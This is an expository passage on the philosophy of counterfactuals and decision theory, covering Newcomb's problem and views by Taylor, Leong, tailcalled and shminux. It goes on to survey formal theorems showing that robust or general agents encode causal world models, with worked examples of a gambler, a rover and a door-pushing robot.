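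Some readers of the post argued that if the laws of physics involve chance, the future is open in a stronger sense, because some events really could have gone differently. This is true, but it doesn't help much with choice. A chess program that used radioactive decay to help pick its moves would have several physically possible futures, but it would play worse.

### Starting from the agent

In 2020, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed reversing the usual order of explanation. Decision theorists tend to start with physics, use it to define the consequences of acts, and then define agents by how they respond to consequences. Taylor starts with an agent that observes, thinks and acts. Price's theory of causation starts from a similar point, but Taylor also tries to reach the laws of physics from there.

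An agent can test some statements by acting. If "When I do A, I will immediately see O" is false, the agent can find that out by doing A. An agent can test "If someone strikes the match, it will light" only if it can strike the match and see what happens. Taylor treats gravity in the same way. An agent chooses a height, drops an object from it, and reads a camera's record of the fall. The law of constant gravity implies a formula for that record, so if the law fails at some height, the agent can expose the failure by choosing that height. Taylor claims only that this tests the law for this apparatus.

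The statement "I will do A" is different, because the agent can make it false by doing B. The same goes for "I will do whatever this function outputs", if the agent can compute the output first. Taylor concludes that neither statement can be a law from the agent's point of view. One reader pointed out that a determinist can accept this and say that the agent's acts follow from a function it doesn't know.

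Taylor therefore considers an agent that knows exactly which computer it runs on. To defy the computer's program at step 1,000, the agent would have to work out what the computer does at that step and then do something else. But the agent's own thinking uses the computer's steps, so by the time it has simulated 1,000 of them, step 1,000 has passed. A faster machine outside could run the simulation and announce the result in advance, but the announcement is a new input, which may change the act. For example, a chess program choosing between moving its rook and taking a pawn could be built to make whichever move the machine doesn't announce, so that no announcement can come true. Taylor holds that free choice and determinism are compatible because the agent cannot know its act in time to contradict it.

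This argument assumes that an agent can learn what it will do only by running its own computation. The agent in the five-and-ten problem uses a proof instead, and a proof about a program can be much shorter than running it. So limited time does not prevent that agent from drawing conclusions about its own choice too early.

Taylor holds that the sentence about the queen has a meaning because White could have tested it by taking the pawn. Chris Leong, who has written widely about counterfactuals on LessWrong, objected that choosing an act is unlike testing a hypothesis about something already there. You learn what a box already held when you open it to see whether it contains an apple or a pear, but when you do B, you make it true that you did B and learn nothing about what you would have done if you hadn't.

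Leong also thought that science doesn't need Taylor's agent, only statements such as "If I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", whether or not anyone could have run the experiment. Taylor saw little difference between the two, but theories about the centre of the sun have consequences for experiments that no agent can perform, and only Leong's version covers them without stretching the meaning of "could". The drawback of his version is that it starts with a counterfactual, though he thinks no one can avoid that.

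Taylor's account is a first step. It involves a single agent, and Taylor looks for contradictions in it but doesn't claim to have proved that there are none. *mystery agency* reaches a related picture through four puzzles about what agents ought to do and can do. It holds that agents have an infallible capacity to "will" various things, whatever their circumstances and the natural order. The paper concedes that this seems crazy when stated outright, but argues that it is almost correct.

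### Leong's circle

Leong came to his view by asking what counterfactuals are. They don't seem to exist literally, since the game in which White took the pawn never happened, but we can't manage without them. He was also dissatisfied with the available theories. He rejects causal decision theory because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he notes that functional decision theory depends on suppositions about mathematics that nobody knows how to construct. He asked what could justify a new notion of counterfactual.

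Suppose a programmer has to justify making White try out moves on an internal board. She will say that the program wins more games than it would otherwise. This compares the program with a version that does not exist, so she has justified one use of counterfactuals with another. Leong argues that any justification does the same, because recommending a way of reasoning involves imagining how things would go for those who adopt it. He says we can't even describe the procedure without phrases like "if given this string of symbols, do that". He concludes that counterfactuals make sense only within a perspective that already uses them. He accepts this circularity because he thinks all justification is ultimately circular.

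On 1 January 2022 he offered $1,000 for the best post that engaged with this idea, for or against.

A tournament would not get the programmer out of the circle. If programs that search beat programs that don't in 900 games out of 1,000, that is a fact about actual games, but to choose which program to enter next week, she has to infer how each would do in games that only one of them will play. The phrase "if given this string, do that" raises a similar difficulty. A table that pairs every input with an output is a mathematical object and involves no counterfactuals, but saying that a machine *follows* the table means saying what it would do with inputs it never receives.

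Leong seems right that we can't fully explain what makes counterfactual reasoning good without reasoning counterfactually, but it is less clear how much this matters. One commenter replied that counterfactuals aren't special here, because the same circularity appears whenever someone tries to justify any claim completely. Leong answered that counterfactuals seem different because they are so fundamental and turn up everywhere, whereas our understanding of chairs, for example, does not seem circular in quite the same way. The contrast with chairs is fair, but logic is just as fundamental. Nobody can defend logic without using it, yet logicians have made a great deal of progress without first resolving this circularity.

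In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, a note from July 2022, Leong moved towards narrower questions. He had found it hard to make progress on how one should reason in general if justification is circular. He then read a post by Stephen Casper and reinterpreted it as an argument made from inside such a circle, which let him ask whether that particular reasoning was correct.

### The machinery of imagination

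One commenter on the prize announcement asked whether Leong wanted to know how people reason counterfactually or how they ought to. The commenter thought the first question was fairly easy to answer in outline. On this view, a brain builds a model of the world, and counterfactual reasoning is a family of operations on that model. The results are only as informative about reality as the model is. The commenter added that this machinery is the same as "the machinery that underlies imagination", which is almost word for word the fourth premise of the argument.

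The commenter's example was the question of whether a rainbow-coloured tree has green leaves. Someone who has watched many cartoons may picture striped leaves, because rainbow-coloured things in cartoons tend to be coloured that way all over. Someone who knows why leaves are green may keep them green. Both imagine a tree and inspect it, and they differ only in what they know and which knowledge they trust more.

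The comment proposes this as a view of how brains work but offers no experiments. The experimental evidence supports shared knowledge of causes better than it supports a single mechanism. Still, the distinction between the machinery and its contents is useful whether or not imagination uses the same machinery. Suppose a programmer tells White's program that pawns capture straight ahead. The program now predicts that the queen will be safe after taking the pawn. Its search works as before, and the programmer can fix the program by correcting that rule of chess, without any theory of counterfactuals.

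The commenter thought Newcomb's problem is like this too, and that people who disagree about it use the same machinery with different ideas about free will and predictors. To get an AI to handle the problem well, the commenter would build it first and then have it read essays on decision theory. Leong replied that there seem to be two kinds of counterfactual, one where we reason only forwards from an act and one where we also reason back to its causes.

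Leong is partly right, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about Newcomb's boxes, whereas agreeing on the facts would correct a mistake about how pawns capture. But the commenter also said that which counterfactuals to use in making decisions is a question for decision theory, and a general account of what counterfactuals are may well not answer it.

### Altered copies of a causal world

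The prize went to *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), in which tailcalled argues that causes are real but counterfactuals are made up. On this view, the world is a causal system that starts in some state and develops according to laws. A counterfactual is an altered copy of that system, as in Pearl's surgery, and people make these copies because they are convenient for learning how the system works. White's program does this almost literally when it copies the board, moves the queen and applies the rules.

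The view needs an argument that causes are more than regularities, since the known laws of physics work about equally well in reverse. tailcalled appealed to entropy, a measure of disorder. The universe began in an unusually ordered state and has become more disordered since. Very few of the histories that the laws allow follow this pattern, so tailcalled concluded that the best explanation is that the early state really generated the later ones. A reader replied that the ordered beginning also needs explaining. tailcalled thought the most likely gap in the argument was its reliance on strict determinism.

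Even if causes are real, we have to know which causal system to copy, and we may need counterfactuals to work that out. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes a test for equations in a causal model. Take a bet on a coin, with W = B × H, where W is 1 if you win, B is 1 if you bet, and H is 1 if the coin lands heads. Suppose the coin landed heads but you didn't bet. To check the equation, we ask whether you win in the closest worlds where you bet and the coin lands heads. On this test, a causal model is correct because certain counterfactuals are true, whereas tailcalled explains counterfactuals in terms of causes.

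The chess program avoids most of this difficulty because people wrote down the rules of chess in advance. But the rules allow Black to recapture but don't require it, so the score of −8 also depends on the programmer's assumption that Black will find the best reply. The program could not get that assumption by copying the board.

tailcalled also tries to justify causal reasoning from a designer's point of view. Suppose a designer can deploy either of two programs, which behave alike except that the first follows causal decision theory in some situations where the second does not. In those situations the first picks the act with the highest expected utility, so the designer should expect better results from it. The argument assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs, that it has unlimited computing power, and that the designer cares about consequences. The first assumption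 fails if, for example, the code is public and others can read it to predict what the program will do. The conclusion is also only that the best program acts *as if* it followed causal decision theory, because a different procedure that always made the same choices would do equally well.

The designer has already asked what would happen if she deployed each program, so Leong's circularity remains. tailcalled suggests replacing her with evolution, in which many organisms arise and those that reproduce persist, without anyone supposing anything. This explains how creatures could come to reason about causes without an earlier reasoner to justify it. But tailcalled finds it more enlightening to say that they reproduced *because* they reasoned causally, and admits that this explanation may bring the circularity back.

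### Finding out which world is actual

shminux wants to drop the alternatives altogether. Nobody changes the world by deciding, on this view. A person who decides is like a passenger who watches the road and discovers where the car is going, and the feeling of steering is an illusion. To analyse a decision, we list the possible worlds with their payoffs and probabilities, and see in which of them the agent does best.

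The method quickly handles the case of twins who reason identically and must each cooperate or defect. In one world both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, and in the other both defect and get $1,000 each. shminux leaves out worlds where the twins choose differently, because they are as impossible as worlds where 1 = 2.

By that standard, the world where White takes the pawn is impossible too, since the program's code rules it out. If the list leaves that world out, only one world remains and there is nothing to compare. If the list includes it, the list contains something the agent will not do, together with what would follow. This case differs from the twins' case only in what the agent knows. A twin knows before choosing that the choices will match, but White's program doesn't know its own move until it has compared the scores. The list therefore reintroduces options, which the first premise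 describes as acts the agent has not yet ruled out.

The rest of the old dispute recurs over how to assign the probabilities. In shminux's version of the smoking problem, a lesion replaces the gene and gives people a 99% chance of cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of lesion or no lesion, smoking or not, and cancer or not. Suppose smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer $1,000,000. Whether she should smoke then depends on how likely the lesion is in the worlds where she smokes and in those where she doesn't.

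| Probability of the lesion | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% whether or not she smokes | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% if she smokes, 10% if she doesn't | $109,000 | $892,000 |

A causal theorist would use the first row. An evidentialist whose statistics matched the second row would use that one, unless she knew something about herself that removed the correlation. shminux recommends smoking and says it doesn't matter whether the correlation comes from a common cause or a direct link. But the list of worlds doesn't determine which row to use.

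The commenter who described the two levels also pressed shminux on where the list of possible worlds comes from. A description of a situation doesn't include one, and nobody has a general procedure for producing it. If two agents each list worlds by working out what the other would do, neither may ever finish. shminux answered that the post was not proposing a decision theory, because agents can't affect the world and can only learn about it. This removes the objection, but it also means the view is no longer an alternative to the others as a method for choosing, even though the post claims that thinking this way leads to better decisions.

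Deciding also differs from ordinary learning. *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* (2025) discusses the claim that the facts do not settle which beliefs about one's own acts are true. Someone who stands up because she expected to was right, but she would also have been right if she had expected to stay seated and therefore stayed. If White's program predicted its own move and then played it, a prediction of any legal move would come true, including the one that loses the queen. Something has to select among the predictions that would come true, and doing so by comparing their payoffs is choosing in the ordinary sense.

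### Where a designer would notice the difference

A programmer could hold any of these views and write the same chess program. It would list the legal moves, try each on a copy of the board, score the results and play the best one. The programmer would not need to decide whether the capture was "really" possible, whether causation depends on agents, or whether anyone can justify counterfactuals without circular reasoning.

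The programmer would have to take a side if something besides the move depended on the program's choice. Suppose Black has a copy of White's program and ran it last night to find out which of two openings White will play. Opening A is worth 3 points to White if Black has not prepared for it and 0 if Black has. Opening B is worth 2 points if Black has not prepared for it and 1 if Black has. Under shminux's method, White lists only the worlds where Black prepared for the opening that White plays. A is then worth 0 and B is worth 1, so White plays B. A program that holds Black's preparation fixed and changes only its own move gets no stable answer, because whichever opening Black prepared for, the other is worth more. The man who could meet Death in Damascus or Aleppo has the same problem. tailcalled's argument for causal decision theory doesn't apply here, because the program affects Black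 through its code as well as its moves.

Leong and the commenter on imagination also disagree about how much a designer should settle in advance. If the commenter is right, a designer can supply a model that learns and a way of querying it, and leave the agent to work out which counterfactuals to trust. This should work for the rainbow-coloured tree, since the agent may one day see unusual trees, but it is riskier for the agent's own acts. An agent that wrongly expects an act to go badly will avoid it, and so may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

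## Proofs about agents that adapt to changed conditions, 2022 to 2026

A designer can find out something about what an agent has learned by changing its surroundings and seeing whether it still does well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

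The definition contains a counterfactual, but an observer has to evaluate it. A system can meet the definition without considering any counterfactuals itself.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the cheese is now usually on the left, or the mouse slips 75% of the time, a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

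Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving each variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. An experimenter can change one mechanism, let the mouse learn over repeated trials, and see whether its policy changes.

The same method can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means. If the mouse's choice stops affecting its position, it no longer adapts to the ice or the cheese. These tests resemble the contingency degradation tests on rats.

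Because the definition allows for learning, even a model-free learner can meet it. After enough failures on the right, it would go left, without representing where either move leads. Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. They similarly count the training of a typical AI system as an agent, but not the fixed policy that training produces.

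*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the definition does not determine what counts as a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method identifies an agent only in the version that has them. A reader of the researchers' online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, objected that people who reflect can change their policy after a single event, whereas the method treats a policy as fixed within each trial. Someone must also choose the variables before applying the method, as with Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

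### Adapting without practice

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, require an agent to adapt without practising first. The agent may observe some features of its environment, then makes one decision and receives a payoff. Conditions may differ from those in training (a *distribution shift*). The agent is told what has changed and must choose well immediately. For example, a doctor may move to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment with random treatments there first.

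The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as by fixing its value, raising it by a constant amount, or switching yes to no. A *mixture* is a random choice among several local interventions, each with a given probability. The agent has to cope with every such mixture on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe.

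Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision affects its payoff but none of the other things that affect the payoff. For example, a forecast affects the forecaster's reputation but not the weather. The second is that no single policy is best under all conditions, since an agent with such a policy would not need to know anything about its environment.

They measure performance by *regret*, the difference between the average payoff of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own policy. Their three theorems are:

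1. If an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, an observer who knows its policies and how its payoff is calculated can work out the causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including both the arrows and the probabilities.
2. If the agent has a little regret, the observer can work out an approximate model. For small regret, the largest possible error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links.
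3. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can find the best policy under any of these shifts, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments, in the same sense as the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. One exception is an environment where a variable affects only another variable's spread around its average, and only the average matters to the agent. Changing the first variable never changes the best decision, so an observer can learn nothing about it from the agent's choices.

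According to Richens and Everitt, a result that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 shows only that some optimal controller responds to a system's state by a fixed rule, which could be trivial. The result is often taken to mean that every good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt's own theorem is more definite, because it specifies what an observer can recover and from which behaviour.

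### Reading a causal model off a gambler's bets

A small example illustrates the proof. A gambler can bet that a seed will sprout. Betting pays 1 if the seed sprouts and 0 if it doesn't, while declining always pays 0.4. Let X be whether the seed gets water and Y whether it sprouts. The gambler sees neither X nor Y, but someone tells her about every intervention, and she always makes the choice with the higher average payoff. An observer knows the payoffs and sees only whether she bets.

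A single choice shows which option is better, but not by how much. The observer can measure the difference by gradually making the better option worse until the gambler switches to the other one.

Suppose someone waters the seed, which is the intervention do(X = 1), and the gambler bets. The experimenter then announces that the seed will be prevented from sprouting with probability q, and raises q until the gambler stops betting at q = 0.5. If a watered seed sprouts with probability p, betting is worth p(1 − q), which must equal 0.4 at the switching point. So 0.5p = 0.4, and p = 0.8.

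Now suppose someone keeps the seed dry, written do(X = 0), and the gambler declines to bet. This time the experimenter forces the seed to sprout with probability q, and the gambler starts betting when q reaches 0.25. If p is now the probability that a dry seed sprouts, betting is worth q + (1 − q)p. At q = 0.25 this gives 0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4, so p is 0.2.

Setting X changes the probability of Y from 0.2 to 0.8, so X causes Y. Causal models of this kind have no loops, so Y does not also cause X.

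The observer can also work out how often the seed normally gets water. Suppose nobody interferes with the watering, and the gambler stops betting when the probability of preventing the seed from sprouting reaches 0.2. Then 0.8p = 0.4, so p, the probability that the seed normally sprouts, is 0.5. Watered seeds sprout 80% of the time and dry ones 20%, so the seed must get water half the time. The observer learns this without seeing any watering, even though the gambler's payoff depends only on her bet and whether the seed sprouts.

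The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, and then to the causes of those. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition that, to keep getting a good payoff whatever changes, an agent has to allow for everything that affects the payoff, directly or indirectly.

### Agents that make mistakes

If the gambler sometimes makes the worse choice, the observer can only estimate these probabilities. If her regret never exceeds 0.05, the values of betting and declining may differ by up to 0.05 when she switches. From the same switching points, the observer can then infer that a watered seed sprouts with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, and a dry seed with a probability between about 0.13 and 0.27. These ranges do not overlap, so the observer can still be sure that X causes Y. Halving this limit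 on regret would halve the width of both ranges.

If her regret could be as high as 0.2, the ranges would be 0.40 to 1 and 0 to about 0.47. They overlap, so the observer would leave out the arrow. Because of this caution, the approximate model in the proof can omit real arrows but never includes false ones.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had one decision between two options, and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an imperfect agent by calculating the best policy and choosing at random whenever the worse option was within the regret limit. With a limit of 30% of the difference between the two options' average payoffs before the shift, the method found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, whereas guessing which variable caused the other would be right half the time. Average errors seemed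 to grow more slowly than in proportion to the regret, which is consistent with the theorem's limit on the worst case.

The simulation shows that the method tolerates considerable mistakes, at least in very small environments. But the researchers calculated the agent's policies from the true model instead of having the agent learn them, so the simulation gives no evidence about whether ordinary training produces agents this robust.

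The theorems imply that some kinds of training cannot produce an agent that copes with every shift in conditions. Paired records of barometer needles and storms, for example, do not determine what happens when someone moves the needle. If any learning method could produce such an agent from these records alone, an observer could use the agent's behaviour to work out something the records leave open. The agent needs further evidence, such as data from the changed conditions, or assumptions that happen to be true.

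### Recovering a model and using one

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's best decisions under these shifts are enough to answer every question about the variables that affect its payoff at the middle level of Pearl's hierarchy, intervention. This is surprising, because the observer sees only how one variable, the decision, responds to the changes. In slides from 2024, Causal Incentives, a research group that works on causal models of agents, places the theorem at this level and repeats that the level above, counterfactuals, almost always contains more information.

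So answers to retrospective questions do not generally follow. Suppose a seed got water and sprouted, and we want to know how likely it is that it would have sprouted if it had stayed dry. As with Ted's exposure to asbestos, the two probabilities don't settle the answer, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. The gambler's best bets are the same whatever the answer is, so she doesn't need to know it and we can't infer it from her behaviour.

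The gambler may also never use a causal model. She could have memorised three rules: stop at 0.5 if the seed is watered, start at 0.25 if it is dry, and stop at 0.2 if nobody has interfered with the watering. These contain all the information the observer used, but she can follow them without asking what would happen if someone watered the seed. Richens and Everitt accurately describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but the title of their paper suggests more. In terms of the three readings of "must", they have proved that an observer can recover a model, but not that the agent uses one.

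A defender could reply that memorising rules is feasible only in small examples. With dozens of variables and every mixture of interventions on them, the list of rules would be enormous, while the causal model that generates them could be compact. An agent with limited memory would probably do better to store the model and work out the rules from it. This argument seems plausible, but it concerns efficient design, and the theorems don't depend on how the agent stores information.

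Looking inside an agent can provide evidence that it uses a model. Richens and Everitt mention a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data. The same kind of test would show whether the fisherman uses a model. The experiment shows that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves, but the network was not choosing moves in order to win.

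The ban on practice is also needed to conclude that the agent already has the model. Suppose the gambler could place a few thousand practice bets after each change. She could then learn the better option by keeping one score for betting and another for declining, and would switch at the same points. An observer would recover the same causal model from her bets, even though she knew nothing about watering or seeds before she practised and got the information from the environment each time.

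### When nobody says what has changed

The theorem assumes that the agent is told about each shift, but real agents often have to notice changes for themselves. Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem is still relevant to such agents because being told makes the task easier, and whatever an agent needs for the easier task it also needs for the harder one. An agent that can adapt without the announcements could ignore them. But an agent that relies on them has to understand descriptions of changes in terms of the experimenter's variables, and the theorem doesn't explain how it could learn to divide up the world that way.

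The range of shifts the agent must handle is a more serious limitation. No doctor can treat patients well after every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that handle fewer shifts reveal part of the causal model, but they leave open which part. They also exclude changes in the agent's goal and shifts that introduce new variables, such as a disease nobody has seen before.

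Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, consider an agent that must work out what has changed while it acts. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly and sees only part of the state of its surroundings. In their causal version, the state consists of variables linked by causal arrows, and a shift is an intervention on them. The agent assigns a probability to every combination of state and shift, and updates these probabilities after each observation.

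They give the example of a delivery rover that learned to drive in a mild climate and now works somewhere else. Suppose the rover initially assigns a 10% probability to icy ground. Its attempts to move forward succeed 90% of the time on dry ground and 50% of the time on ice. After one failure, the probability of ice rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 0.36. If a short route is worth 10 on dry ground and −10 on ice, while a long route is worth 4 on either, the rover should take the short route only when the probability of ice is below 0.3, so one failure is enough to make the long route the better choice.

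The value of each route is a straight line when plotted against the probability of ice, and the value of the best choice follows whichever line is higher. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the best value keeps this shape, made of straight pieces and bending only upwards, for plans with any fixed number of steps, even when the agent doesn't know which shift has occurred. Standard planning algorithms for POMDPs rely on this shape.

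However, the agent can't always identify the shift. If a fair coin starts to come up heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning over half the tails, or all the tails and half the heads. An agent that sees only the final results can't distinguish these interventions.

Unlike the gambler, this agent uses a causal model by design. It works out what would follow from each act under each possible shift and compares the results, as the first three premises describe. But the designers supply the model at the start, so Ceriscioli and Mohan show what an agent can do with a causal model without showing that it needs one.

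### Decisions that affect the environment

The third premise concerns a model in which the agent's own act is a variable it can set. The 2024 theorem shows little about the effects of that variable, because it assumes that the decision affects only the payoff. The gambler's bet doesn't affect the seed, only how much she wins. An observer can work out how watering affects sprouting, but already knew what the bet affects.

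Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to decisions that change the environment, such as a factory robot's decision to move its tools. They identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. They also apply their results to sequences of decisions.

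The basic method appears in a shorter paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025). In their example, the decision affects X, X affects Y, and the payoff depends on the decision and Y. We can adapt it to the seed by supposing that a gardener hears which way the gambler bets, and that this influences whether he waters the seed. The gambler now bets either for or against sprouting, and wins 1 if she is right. Watered seeds sprout 90% of the time and dry ones 30%. (The paper describes the payoff as "D AND Y", but its calculation rewards the agent for matching Y.)

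If someone keeps the seed dry, the gambler bets against sprouting and wins 70% of the time. The experimenter then gradually raises the probability of forcing the seed to sprout, and the gambler changes her bet when it reaches 2/7. At that point she must think the seed is equally likely to sprout or not, so (5/7)p = 0.5, where p is the probability that a dry seed fails to sprout. This gives p = 0.7, the true value.

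The method works because fixing the watering removes the bet's influence on the seed. For the same reason, these experiments provide no information about how the bet influences the gardener. The algorithm in the shorter paper requires the observer to already know which variables the decision directly affects, and it does not recover the probabilities of those effects.

A better algorithm would not always help, because the agent's choices may not contain the information. Imagine two gardens with gardeners who respond to the bets in opposite ways:

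| | Garden A | Garden B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of watering after a bet for sprouting | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of watering after a bet against sprouting | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that a bet for sprouting wins | 66% | 42% |
| Chance that a bet against sprouting wins | 58% | 34% |

In both gardens, betting for sprouting is better than betting against it by 8 percentage points. That advantage is the chance of sprouting after a bet for it, plus the chance after a bet against it, minus 1. The gardens differ only in that these two chances are swapped, so the advantage is the same in both, and the gardens still match under every local intervention on watering or sprouting. A gambler with no regret would therefore make the same bets in both gardens under every shift, and nobody could tell from her bets whether betting for sprouting makes watering more or less likely.

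She could also choose perfectly without knowing this. It would be enough to know how watering affects sprouting and that the two chances of watering add up to 80%. So an agent can adapt to every change in this environment and still be unable to say what its own act would do to the seed, which is the prospective counterfactual the second premise requires.

The gambler would need to know more if she had another goal. If she cared only about the seed sprouting, she should bet for sprouting in garden A and against it in garden B. An observer who saw her succeed at both goals could tell the gardens apart.

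## Proofs about agents that achieve many goals, 2025 and 2026

The gambler in the two gardens would have needed to know what her bets did to the seed if she had had a second goal. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved a general result of this kind: if an agent can achieve enough different goals in one environment, an observer can work out from its choices what each of its acts does. The theorem bears on a long dispute about whether an agent needs a model to behave competently.

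### Good regulators and robots without models

Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of their 1970 paper that any good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

Conant and Ashby proved only that an optimal regulator follows a fixed rule. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that "optimal" here means keeping the environment as predictable as possible, and that Conant and Ashby counted the rule itself as a model, even though it may require the same action in every state. If a greenhouse stays at the right temperature whenever its heater runs on low, a heater stuck on low is an optimal regulator, and by this standard it is also a model of the greenhouse.

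Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to good regulators that are not, in their phrase, "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have also objected to the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "good".

Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that covers every good regulator, but the model in their theorem is an observer's interpretation of the agent. The observer decides which conditions count as good. If the agent and its environment can start in some state and stay within those conditions forever, the observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as the agent senses new things. For example, if a room should stay between 19 and 25 degrees, someone could read a thermostat's "on" state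 as the belief that the room is below 22 degrees and its "off" state as the belief that it is above. Another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. The beliefs can also be trivial, as with the heater stuck on low, which has only one state. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that good regulators behave as if they had a model.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against models in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), proposing that the world is its own best model. A robot that can observe its surroundings at every moment can react to them without storing a description. Researchers in artificial life have since built many simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Richens and colleagues concede that the success of model-free agents at a wide range of tasks has largely supported Brooks. They ask whether such agents can keep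 succeeding as tasks become more varied and take more steps.

### Offering the agent a choice

The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an act, and the probabilities of the possible next states are fixed and depend only on the present state and the act. The agent always observes which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model is a list of approximate values for these probabilities. Each value is a prospective estimate of how likely a given next state would be if the agent took a given act in a given state.

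The simplest goals are to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these subgoals, and the number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent does not have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 50% and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

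The proof uses the agent's choice between alternatives to determine what it knows. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor beside a sticky door, and each push opens the door with probability p. An observer gives the robot this goal: either ring a bell, then push the door 25 times and have it open *at most* k times, or flash a light, then push it 25 times and have it open *more than* k times. The robot's first act commits it to one option, so it can't try the door before deciding.

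The observer repeats the offer with increasing values of k. The robot should flash the light when k is low and ring the bell when k is high. If p is 0.5, the chance of more than 11 openings is 0.655, so a perfect robot still flashes the light at k = 11. At k = 12, the two alternatives are equally likely. At k = 13, the chance of at most 13 openings is 0.655, so it rings the bell. The switch comes at 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate for p of 0.48 or 0.52.

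A robot with a failure rate of 50% may choose the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one. The robot could switch anywhere from 11 to 14, so the estimate would be between 0.44 and 0.56. In either case, the observer learns roughly how often the door opens without seeing the robot push it. Repeating the procedure for every state, act and result gives the complete world model.

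### How accurate the model must be

Each push adds two subgoals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. With the opening signal, 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. For goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is never more than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this limit for p = 0.5.

| Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 201 | Depth 5,001 |
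|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that performs badly must have encoded an accurate model if it performs no worse on very deep goals. The limit on the model's error is loose, since the errors in the door example were at most 0.02 and 0.06. The limit comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which loses some precision because it uses only the average and spread of the number of openings.

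The theorem also includes an approximation for small failure rates δ and large goal depths n, in which the error scales as δ/√n + 1/n. This seems to conflict with the formula, where a perfect agent's error shrinks only as 1/√n. For such an agent, making the goals four times as deep would halve the error under the formula but quarter it under the approximation.

Both statements are true, because both are upper limits. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average. Its estimate is therefore off by at most about one divided by the number of pushes, which produces the 1/n term. An imperfect agent can also switch at nearby values of k where the two alternatives are about equally likely, which adds the δ/√n term. But this argument treats the number of openings as normally distributed, which is accurate only when there are many pushes and few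 failures. With the constants in the proof, the second limit for a perfect agent is about 0.12 at depth 51, which is no improvement on the first limit of 0.10. At depth 201 it is about 0.03, compared with 0.05.

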